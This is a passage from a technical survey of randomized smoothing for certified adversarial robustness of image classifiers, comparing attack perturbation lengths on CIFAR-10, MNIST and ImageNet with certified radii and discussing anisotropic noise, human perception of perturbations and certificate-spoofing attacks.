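| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 7.0 |

If the attacker has to clip pixels to the valid range, the perturbation can be somewhat shorter, because a black pixel can't become darker. A defender who wants to cover every change up to ε still needs the full radius, because every pixel can change by ε in at least one direction.

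No classifier could be correct everywhere within an l_2 radius of 7 of every MNIST digit, which is the radius needed to contain l_∞ perturbations at ε = 0.25. A typical digit has an l_2 norm of about 9.2. Because pixel values are never negative, two such digits are at most √(9.2² + 9.2²) = 13.0 apart, and their midpoint is at most 6.5 from each. If the digits belong to different classes, a classifier that is correct throughout a radius of 7 around both would have to assign the midpoint to both classes. A defence designed for l_∞ could still exist, since the l_∞ cube is far smaller than the l_2 ball around it.

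FGSM often succeeds with a much smaller ε than these settings. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the average was 0.015, or about four grey levels. That corresponds to a length of 0.83, almost the same as DeepFool's 0.85 on the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found FGSM perturbations to be about five times as long as DeepFool's, but they used one ε for the whole dataset, which had to be large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images and was therefore larger than most images needed.

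The result is similar for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. If its weights are normally distributed with mean zero, the FGSM direction reaches the boundary after 1.25 times the shortest l_2 distance. The sign of the gradient is therefore a fairly efficient direction even in l_2, and much of the extra length of FGSM's perturbations comes from fixing ε in advance.

Taking several small steps reduces ε further. Iterative FGSM needed an average ε of 0.0078 on CIFAR-10, which is two grey levels and corresponds to an l_2 length of at most 0.43. The l_∞ version of Carlini-Wagner needed 0.0092, which corresponds to a length of at most 0.51.

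The lowest-bit change that Carlini and Wagner describe for their l_∞ attack on ImageNet has an l_2 norm of at most 2.03 at 299 by 299 pixels, or 1.52 at 224 by 224. Their measurements fit that description best when the attack can produce any wrong class. The largest change to a coordinate then averaged 0.004, or one grey level. It averaged 0.006 (about 1.5 grey levels) for a random target class and 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) for the hardest target class.

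### JSMA and other sparse attacks

The perturbations that change few pixels are among the longest in l_2. Papernot and colleagues needed to alter 32 pixels of an MNIST digit on average, setting each to full brightness. Most of an MNIST image is black, so nearly every altered pixel can change by 1, and the perturbation can be up to √32 ≈ 5.7 long. At their limit of 112 pixels, it could reach √112 ≈ 10.6.

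Carlini and Wagner also ran JSMA on CIFAR-10, where it made 20 to 25 changes on average to reach the easiest wrong class, depending on whether it used the logits or the softmax probabilities. If each change affects a single colour channel, 20 changes have an l_2 norm of at most 4.5. For a mid-grey image the norm would be at most 2.2, because no channel could move by more than 0.5. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because testing every pair of coordinates would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

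Their own l_0 attack needs far fewer pixels, with averages of 8.5 on MNIST, 5.9 on CIFAR-10 and 48 on ImageNet for the easiest class. These perturbations may still be long in l_2 norm. Changing one colour pixel from black to white gives a length of √3 = 1.73, about the same as an FGSM step of eight grey levels in every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image. The length grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed, so 5.9 pixels can give a length of 4.2 and 48 pixels a length of 12.

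### Coverage at each length

The next table compares these lengths with certified accuracy. The fourth column gives each length rounded up to the next radius with a published certified accuracy for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The "2019" column gives that accuracy, in per cent, and the "stronger" column gives the accuracy of better-trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, these are the best of the variants that Salman and colleagues trained, most of them with extra data. On ImageNet, they are the diffusion-denoising classifiers of Carlini and colleagues up to radius 2.0. At radius 2.5, the column gives the 23% that the ensemble method DRT certifies at radius 3.0, since at least as many images must be certified at 2.5.

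| Attack | Dataset | Length | Radius | 2019 | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner l_2, easiest class | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 61 | 81 |
| Carlini-Wagner l_2, random class | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 43 | 63 |
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 43 | 63 |
| L-BFGS (estimate) | CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 32 | 52 |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 22 | 40 |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 10 | 25 |
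| JSMA, easiest class | CIFAR-10 | up to 4.5 | – | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner l_2, easiest class | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.5 | 49 | 71 |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 0.91 | 1.0 | 37 | 54 |
| Carlini-Wagner l_2, random class | ImageNet | 0.96 | 1.0 | 37 | 54 |
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | ImageNet | 1.52 | 2.0 | 19 | 30 |
| Carlini-Wagner l_2, hardest class | ImageNet | 2.22 | 2.5 | 15 | at least 23 |
| FGSM, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet | 6.09 | – | – | – |

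The 2019 classifier in the first row is correct on 77% of clean images, so on another 16% its prediction is correct but its certificate is too small. An attack on those images may or may not succeed.

Each row uses the noise level that suits its radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole column.

Rounding the lengths up also understates some entries. For an l_∞ limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images at the exact radius of 0.435, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. Blum and colleagues list 60.8% for the same group in their comparison, but the 68.2% is for the best of all the models in Salman's paper, including those with extra training data. Smoothing therefore protects about two thirds of the images against an l_∞ attacker limited to two grey levels, which is the average change that iterative FGSM needed against an undefended network.

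The guarantee covers at most a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at eight grey levels, the usual limit in research on l_∞ attacks. On ImageNet, it covers about three in ten images against a change of one grey level, and none of these classifiers has a certificate for four. Certifying four would take an l_2 radius of 6.09, which requires σ of at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 votes agree. At σ = 2, the predicted class would need 99.9% of the votes, and noise that strong leaves very little visible detail in the images.

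Smoothing offers no useful guarantee against JSMA. On MNIST, a guarantee covering 32 pixels that change from black to white would require σ of at least 1.5 and a unanimous vote. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 classifiers certify 4% of images at radius 2.25, and the stronger ones certify 17%. That radius barely covers 20 changes, even if every channel starts at mid-grey. The smoothed classifier may still resist many sparse perturbations in practice, but the l_2 theorem can't establish that.

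### Perturbations made for a different network

All the lengths in the table come from attacks on ordinary networks. An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing might use such a perturbation unchanged, and one who does would compute a new perturbation against g. The certificate covers both because the proof uses only the length of δ. The two perturbations can differ greatly once they are longer than R.

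If the decision boundary of the smoothed classifier g is flat and lies at distance R from the input, a perturbation pointing straight at it needs length R to reach it. One at an angle θ to that direction needs length R/cos θ, which is 2R at 60 degrees. A perturbation aimed at another network's boundary will usually point in a less effective direction for g, so it may not change g's prediction even when it lies well outside the certified ball. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that g is robust, and a fair test requires an attack on g itself.

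An attacker can also lengthen the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner average of 0.17 is roughly the length needed to fool one undefended CIFAR-10 network, but an attacker could use 0.5 against g if people would still classify the image correctly. It is therefore useful to compare g and the undefended network at the same perturbation length.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations have an average length of 0.17. Since no length is negative, at most 34% of the images can need a perturbation of length 0.5 or more, so the attack leaves the undefended network with an accuracy of at most 34% at that length. The same calculation gives at most 17% at length 1.0. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues get at least 43% and 22% of the images right at those two lengths, against any attack, and the stronger smoothed classifiers get at least 63% and 40% right.

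Part of this difference might be due to the networks, since the undefended one was small and only 80% accurate. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network with the same architecture as their base classifier on clean images and attacking it with DeepFool. Smoothing still did substantially better, even though DeepFool is not the strongest attack and therefore overstates the undefended network's robustness.

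However, longer measured perturbations don't prove that a defence works. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation raised the average perturbation length on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60 for a random target class, yet their attack still succeeded on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for five more epochs on images perturbed by DeepFool, which increased the relative length by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% on one CIFAR-10 network.

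The choice of attack can also distort such measurements. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images instead, measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the benefit. Measurements with DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first pass, but those with FGSM did not.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

Because a vote has no useful gradient, attacks on g use the network's softmax probabilities on noisy copies of the input, as SmoothAdv does in training. After each gradient step, the attacker shrinks the total perturbation to the chosen length if it is longer.

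Cohen and colleagues used such an attack to measure how much robustness the certificate misses. They took an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, certified each image, and attacked the correctly classified ones at distances beyond R. The attack used 1,000 noisy copies at each of its 20 steps.

| Attacker's limit | Images on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1.5R | 17% |
| 2R | 53% |

For at least 53% of these images, the certified radius R is more than half the true distance to an error, and for at least 17% it is more than two thirds. The certificates are therefore fairly informative on a real network, unlike in the constructed example, where the true distance was infinite.

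On the remaining images, the attack was limited to distance 1.5R and failed 83% of the time. If f were linear around an image, an error would lie exactly at distance R, and a perfect attack with this limit would always succeed. So either the boundary curves away from the image in most cases, or the attack missed many errors. It probably missed some, because it maximised the average loss over the noisy copies, and Salman and colleagues later showed that averaging the probabilities before computing the loss works better.

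Salman and colleagues tested their improved attack, SmoothAdv, on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Its strength depended heavily on the number of noisy copies of the image used at each step. With one copy, it did worse than an ordinary attack that ignored the smoothing and targeted the base classifier f. It improved steadily up to 128 copies and not noticeably after that. Using too few copies therefore makes a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is. With 20 steps, 128 copies take 2,560 forward and backward passes through the network for each image.

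Salman and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients from the network. The gradient of an average over Gaussian noise has a second form:

gradient of the average score = average of (noise vector / σ²) × score

The attacker only needs the score on each noisy copy, and the formula works even when that score is a vote of 0 or 1. This attacks g directly in principle, but it was weak in practice, and Salman and colleagues suspect that the estimate varies too much.

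A short calculation supports this. The gradient of a vote share has length at most 0.40/σ, but each noise vector divided by σ² has length √d/σ. On CIFAR-10, with a tied vote and 128 copies, the random error in the estimate has a typical length of 3.5/σ, nearly nine times the gradient's maximum length. Reducing the error to that maximum would take nearly 10,000 copies per step, and many more on ImageNet.

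A smoothed classifier's accuracy against worst-case perturbations lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack. Salman and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained with SmoothAdv, have higher certified accuracies than the accuracies they measured for the 2019 classifiers under attack. The certified accuracies of the new classifiers are therefore also upper bounds on the worst-case accuracies of the 2019 classifiers.

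| Perturbation length | Certified for the 2019 classifiers | Upper limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |

The true accuracy of the 2019 classifiers under the worst perturbation of length 0.5 is thus between 43% and 58%. The upper limit could be slightly too low for the ideal g, because Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error, and an attacker can cause abstentions without changing the most likely class.

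A better attack could lower the numbers in the right-hand column but not those in the left. An attack can succeed inside a certified radius only if the certificate is false, as Khilji and colleagues found with AuditVotes in 2026.

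## Certified regions larger than the ball

Under Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the vote shares p_A and p_B certify only a ball around the input x. The ball cannot extend past the nearest decision boundary of g, even if every other boundary is far away. Suppose the inputs lie in a plane, and g returns class A everywhere inside a rectangle centered at x that is 1 wide and 4 tall. The largest disc around x that fits in this rectangle has an area of 0.79, while the rectangle has an area of 4. In thousands of dimensions, the ball can be a tiny fraction of the safe region's volume.

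To certify more of that region, a defender can gather more information about f or change the noise.

### The gradient of the vote

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues use both A's vote share and its gradient. This changes only the proof, since the noise, the smoothed classifier and therefore every prediction stay the same.

A two-dimensional example shows how this helps. Suppose x is at the origin, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, and the attacker pushes the input upwards. If the defender knows only p_A, the worst possible f returns A everywhere below a horizontal line at height 0.641. For that f, A's share initially falls by 0.351 per unit of distance, the steepest fall possible for a share of 90%. If the defender measures a gentler slope, f can't be this worst case.

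If the measured slope is zero, the noisy copies labelled B must balance above and below x. In the worst case, f returns A in a horizontal band between −0.822 and 0.822 and B on either side of it. The attacker must push the input by 0.822 before A loses its majority, so the certified radius grows by 28%.

The proof extends the Neyman-Pearson argument. Once the gradient is known, A's worst region contains the points whose likelihood ratio is below a straight line instead of a constant. The ratio grows exponentially with height, and an exponential curve can lie below a straight line only between two crossing points, which form the edges of the band. Let w₁ and w₂ be the heights of the upper and lower edges, in units of σ. They satisfy

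Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ · (length of the gradient)

and the certified radius is σr, where r solves Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½. (The published formula gives the gradient the opposite sign.) The table shows the radius at σ = 0.5.

| p_A | Steepest possible slope | Half as steep | Zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.127 | 0.194 | 0.340 |
| 90% | 0.641 | 0.715 | 0.822 |
| 99% | 1.163 | 1.215 | 1.288 |

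The relative gain is largest when the vote is close. In the earlier example, where f errs only on an interval around x and A gets 54% of the votes, the slope is zero by symmetry, and using it raises the certified radius from 0.10 to 0.43. The vote share and slope alone can't certify a larger radius, even though the true radius is infinite, because a classifier that returns A inside a band and B outside it could have the same share and slope.

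Higher derivatives would distinguish these two classifiers. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the derivatives of all orders at x determine the vote shares everywhere, so in principle they also determine the exact region where A has a majority. The dimension limits on l_∞ radii hold for certificates based only on vote shares, so they don't apply to this approach.

The gradient also changes the region's shape. The region extends furthest in the direction in which A gains votes and least in the opposite direction, and that shortest distance is the l_2 radius. At the steepest possible slope, f must return A on a half-plane and nowhere else, and the certified region is that whole half-plane. For the two-coordinate linear classifier used earlier, adding the gradient raises the certified l_1 and l_∞ radii to the true distances. The l_2 radius was already exact and doesn't change.

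Measuring the gradient is the difficult part. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the whole vector would take 10 billion noisy copies for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. The l_2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, but sampling errors make an estimated vector too long. They therefore take the dot product of two estimates from separate samples, whose errors cancel on average. The l_∞ certificate needs the gradient's l_1 norm, which requires a number of samples proportional to d.

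They tested the method on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The l_2 radius improved only marginally. The l_1 radius improved significantly, though uniform noise still certifies a larger l_1 radius. The l_∞ radius improved slightly on CIFAR-10 with four million copies per image. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves upper limits on how much gradient information can add.

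### A second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure class A's vote share under a second noise distribution and look for the worst classifier f that matches both shares.

In the same plane, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, 80% of the noisy copies land within 0.897 of x. Suppose f returns A for all of them, which the defender can check by drawing a second sample only from inside that circle. This rules out the half-plane with its edge at 0.641, because it cuts through the circle and would give some of these copies the label B. B's 10% must now come from the 20% of copies that land outside the circle. In the worst case, f returns B on the upper half of that outer region, and the attacker needs a push of 0.74 to change the vote.

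In high dimensions, ordinary Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, which limits what a second sample can add. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalised Gaussian, which is still the same in every direction but has more varied lengths. With their ImageNet settings, the length of the noise varies by about 25%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary Gaussian noise. They prove that if f is correct on every noisy copy shorter than a fixed percentile, and d is large enough, the certified l_2 radius is at least

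0.02 · σ√d

The matching l_∞ radius is 0.02σ in any dimension, or about two and a half grey levels at σ = 0.5.

No finite sample can prove that f is correct on every such copy. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with √d. With 100,000 samples, the method still certified slightly more than the standard formula. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) repeated some of the experiments. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

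| Training method | σ | l_2 radius | Standard formula | Double sampling, original | Double sampling, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 0.75 | 38.4 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 21.1 |

The gains are smaller at small radii, where a few of the repeated results fell below those from the standard formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues obtain l_∞ radii by dividing the l_2 radius by √d, so in practice the l_∞ radii improve by the same modest proportion.

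In theory, a single extra distribution could be enough to find the exact radius in a two-class problem. It would have to cover exactly the region where f returns A, so a defender would already need to know that region to construct it. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) extends the idea to any collection of noise distributions and defines the gap between such a certificate and a perfect one.

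### Unequal noise and ellipsoids

A defender can also give each coordinate its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing every coordinate by its σᵢ turns this into equal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the usual theorem applies to the rescaled input. Scaling back gives the condition

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The certified region is an ellipsoid whose longest axes lie along the coordinates that receive the most noise. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues derive it in *ANCER* (2021) by limiting how fast the vote can change. Hong, Kundu and colleagues use the rescaling argument for their method, UCAN, in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), and describe their bounds as tighter. For Gaussian noise the two results are the same, as Hong and Hong had acknowledged in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*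 (2022).

In a two-dimensional, two-class example with σ = (0.25, 1.0), the top class receives 90% of the vote. The certified ellipse extends 0.32 from x along the first coordinate and 1.28 along the second, and its area is 1.29. Equal noise with σ = 0.5 and the same vote gives a disc of radius 0.64, which has the same area but a radius twice the ellipse's shorter semi-axis.

The vote depends on the noise. Let f return A inside a rectangle that extends 0.5 from x along the first coordinate and 2 along the second, and B outside it.

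| Noise | Votes for A | Shortest semi-axis | Longest semi-axis | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 95.4% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 68.3% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| (0.25, 1.0) | 91.1% | 0.34 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

Compared with equal noise of 0.25 along both coordinates, the extra noise along the second lowers A's share of the votes by about 4 percentage points. The certified region changes from a disc of radius 0.42 to an ellipse that extends only 0.34 along the first coordinate but more than three times as far as the disc along the second. The ellipse has a much larger area. But an attacker limited in l_2 can put the whole perturbation along the first coordinate, so the ellipse guarantees an l_2 radius of only 0.34, compared with 0.42 for the disc.

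Eiras and colleagues measure the volume of an ellipsoid with a "proxy radius", the geometric mean of its semi-axes, which equals the ordinary radius for a ball. In high dimensions, one short semi-axis barely changes the proxy radius. An ellipsoid in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 with one semi-axis of 0.1 and all the others equal to 1 has a proxy radius of 0.999, but an attacker may succeed with a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.1. Only the shortest semi-axis is comparable with the certified radius R.

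Hong and colleagues tested two noise patterns that vary across pixels but are the same for every image. One has less noise at the centre, where the object usually is, and the other is a noise map learned for the whole dataset. The learned map increased the certified l_2 radius modestly and the volume of the certified region much more. The centred pattern barely increased the l_2 radius at best, and reduced it on CIFAR-10.

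### Why tuning the noise to each input can void the proof

Choosing the noise separately for each image gives larger gains, with little noise for images near a decision boundary and more for images far from any boundary.

The standard proof assumes that the noise added to x and x + δ has the same σ. A tuning rule may break this assumption because it tunes the noise to each input. In the rectangle example, equal noise with σ = 0.25 gives x a radius of 0.42. If the rule assigns σ = 1 to an input 0.1 to the right of x, A gets only 36% of the votes there and B wins, even though that input is well within the radius.

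*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid guarantees. It also showed that in high dimensions σ may change only very slowly from one input to the next, because even a small change in σ detectably changes the length of the noise. On ImageNet, noise vectors have a typical length of 194 at σ = 0.5 and 196 if σ is 1% larger, and the length varies by only about 0.35 in either case. A worst-case f could therefore distinguish the two noise distributions more than 99% of the time by length alone. Súkeník and colleagues designed a slowly varying σ that satisfies their theory, but Anderson and colleagues note that it did not notably improve certified accuracy.

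### Remembering earlier inputs

ANCER tunes the noise in every coordinate for each image. It maximises the proxy radius while keeping the shortest semi-axis at least as long as the best radius found with equal noise in all coordinates. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, based only on the l_2 ball inside each ellipsoid, for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
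|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, same σ for every image | 51 | 27 | 41 | 12 |
| Equal, tuned to each image | 62 | 39 | 46 | 15 |
| Unequal, tuned to each image | 77 | 53 | 62 | 29 |

To keep these certificates consistent, Eiras and colleagues store every certified input with its region and class. If a later input falls inside a stored region, the system returns the stored class. In the results they report, the system abstains if two regions overlap. Certifying an ImageNet image took 147 seconds instead of 110, and searching the stored regions takes longer as more are added.

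The answers also depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which they would not with a fixed σ. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps in their tests, so order hardly affected their accuracy figures. But an attacker may submit the altered image before the system has seen the original. The system then tunes its noise to the altered image, and the region it would have certified around the original offers no protection.

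UCAN's strongest version uses no memory; a small network takes the clean image and produces a noise level and a constant offset for every pixel. Hong and colleagues report 77% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in their comparison reaches 23%. Their theorem assumes the noise stays as computed from the clean image when an attacker changes the input. A deployed system receives only the altered image, so it can't compute that noise.

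The offset makes this problem worse, because a network that recognises the clean image could produce an offset that pushes f towards the right class. Under the theorem, that offset would stay the same however the attacker altered the image. The reported accuracies may therefore partly measure how well the network recognises clean images, and they are not comparable with ordinary certified accuracy.

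### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev avoid both the memory and the clean image. They prove that σ only has to be constant within the certified ball. If σ is constant up to distance R_σ from x, and the usual vote with that σ gives a radius R_c, the prediction can't change within the smaller of these two distances, because the system behaves there exactly like a smoothed classifier with a fixed σ.

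Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, uses smoothing twice:

1. A smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies that its choice stays the same within R_σ. It uses fixed noise at least as strong as the largest σ on the list.
2. Another smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to classify the image, and certifies the class within R_c.
3. The system returns the class with the smaller radius. Each stage has an error limit of α/2, so the total is at most α.

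The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. All classifiers use diffusion denoising and 10,000 noisy copies. Multiscale, an earlier method with per-input noise, uses the largest σ that can certify the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
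| Dual, no further training | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, further training | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| Multiscale, further training | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |

With further training, the dual method beats σ = 1.0 at every radius shown and Multiscale at every radius except 0. A defender who needs some certificates at radius 2.0 can therefore recover much of the accuracy that σ = 1.0 loses at small radii. But σ = 0.5 alone, without further training, beats both versions of the dual method at every radius shown up to 1.25. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 also beats the dual method up to radius 1.5, and σ = 1.0 certifies 24.0% at radius 2.0, compared with 17.0% for the dual method.

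The dual method's flexibility is a disadvantage when the first stage chooses a poor σ or can certify its choice only within a small radius. The method also takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

### The case for equal noise

With equal noise and a fixed σ, the guarantee for each image is a single number, which readers can compare with the length of an attack's perturbation or with a radius from another paper. An ellipsoid for an ImageNet image needs 150,528 numbers, and whether it covers a perturbation depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its length. Reporting only the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis gives a single comparable number again but discards most of the gain from unequal noise.

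The fixed-σ certificate also needs little besides independent noise samples and a vote count. It doesn't require gradient estimates, stored inputs or a certified choice of σ, and it holds for altered images arriving in any order. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that finding the exact best noise distribution on datasets as large as ImageNet still appeared to be an open problem.

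## Small norms and invisible changes

The certified regions described so far are sets of pixel changes below some length, but adversarial examples worry people because the changes are hard to see. An l_2 certificate addresses this concern only to the extent that Euclidean length measures visibility. Length can be a poor measure of visibility because people may not notice a change much longer than R, while a change shorter than R may alter what the picture shows.

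### Invisible changes with a large norm

Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left gives each coordinate the value of its right-hand neighbour, so the l_2 length of the change is the root-mean-square difference between neighbours multiplied by √d. For a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels, √d is about 388. In a textured picture of fur or gravel, the difference might be 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, which gives a length of 19.4. Even a certified radius of 3.0, which few ImageNet photographs reach, covers the shift only if neighbours differ by less than two grey levels, as they might in an empty sky. A pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide looks the same after the shift, but every coordinate changes by 1, so the length is 388, the largest possible.

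Small movements of this kind can fool networks. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reproduces two examples from earlier work, in which slight shifts and rotations cause a dog to be classified as a cat and a horse as a truck. Although the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, each change has an l_2 norm of at least 15.8 and alters at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates.

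Smooth changes of brightness or colour are also long, because they affect every pixel. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph by five grey levels gives a length of 7.6. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* describes a colour attack and a texture attack, neither of which limits any l_p norm. In that 2019 study, people saw an altered photograph beside the original for three seconds and chose the one that looked real. They chose the altered one 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

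The visibility of a perturbation also depends on where in the image it falls. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) fit the perturbation to the image, keeping it smooth over flat areas and allowing it to be noisy in textured areas and sharp across edges. They compare this to digital watermarking, where texture and contours can hide a strong signal but flat areas show almost any change. Their perturbations have smaller norms than those of comparable attacks, but because texture and edges mask changes, two perturbations of equal norm can differ greatly in visibility.

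### Measurements of what people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured this difference directly. They showed participants a 299-by-299-pixel photograph and let them strengthen a change step by step until it became just noticeable. The analysis covers the 42 participants who passed an attention test. If an l_p norm measured visibility, every kind of change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same norm.

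The table gives the median result for several kinds of change, converted to l_2 lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Photograph | Change | Just-noticeable l_2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw | Along the direction of a projected gradient descent attack | 4.1 |
| Macaw | Every value towards mid-grey | 17.3 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 4.1 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 2.5 |
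| Cat | All colours in a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 2.3 |
| Cat | All colours in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 8.2 |

An even change to the macaw image needed four times the vector length of adversarial noise before people noticed it. Two changes to the cat image are evidence against using any l_p norm to measure visibility. Each altered 288 red values by equal amounts, so at equal strength the two changes have the same l_p norm for every p. Participants noticed the change at 37 grey levels when the altered pixels were around the eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered.

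Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the l_3 norm came closest to having a constant threshold, though the threshold still varied a great deal. They tested only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original to compare. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably notice less.

Other experiments also found that pixel norms are poor measures of visibility. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the altered images closest to an original, and their ranking differed from the l_1 ranking. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected human ratings and found l_p norms unsuitable, but concluded that existing measures of image quality were a solid alternative.

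Sen and colleagues rejected two alternatives, structural similarity, which is a common measure of image quality, and distances between a neural network's internal features. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a much better result for LPIPS, a learned distance that also compares network features. With AlexNet features, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable people found adversarial changes. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of network. Sen and colleagues took their features from Inception V3, the network their adversarial perturbations were designed to fool, so the perturbations changed those features a lot.

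Researchers still use pixel norms largely out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them in attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without giving evidence that the norms match perception well. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) note that attacks still regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without further investigation.

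### Large certificates for wrong answers

If an attacker moves an image outside its certified ball, the smoothed classifier may assign the altered image a wrong class with a large certified radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, called this a "spoofed" certificate and designed the Shadow Attack to produce one. Its perturbations have a large l_2 norm, but they vary smoothly across the image and mostly lighten or darken it without changing the balance of colours.

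Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. For every image on which the classifier did not abstain, the attack found an altered version that changed the answer. A version of the attack limited to lightening and darkening succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labeled an altered image of a black swan as a "hook". The table compares the average certified radius of unaltered images with that of the altered, misclassified ones.

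| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average than the unaltered ones. This is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at σ = 0.25, and the difference is small. To save computation, they tried only ten of the wrong classes on ImageNet, so a wider search might have found larger radii. SmoothAdv training did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10, where the average radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.60 for unaltered images and 0.65 for altered ones.

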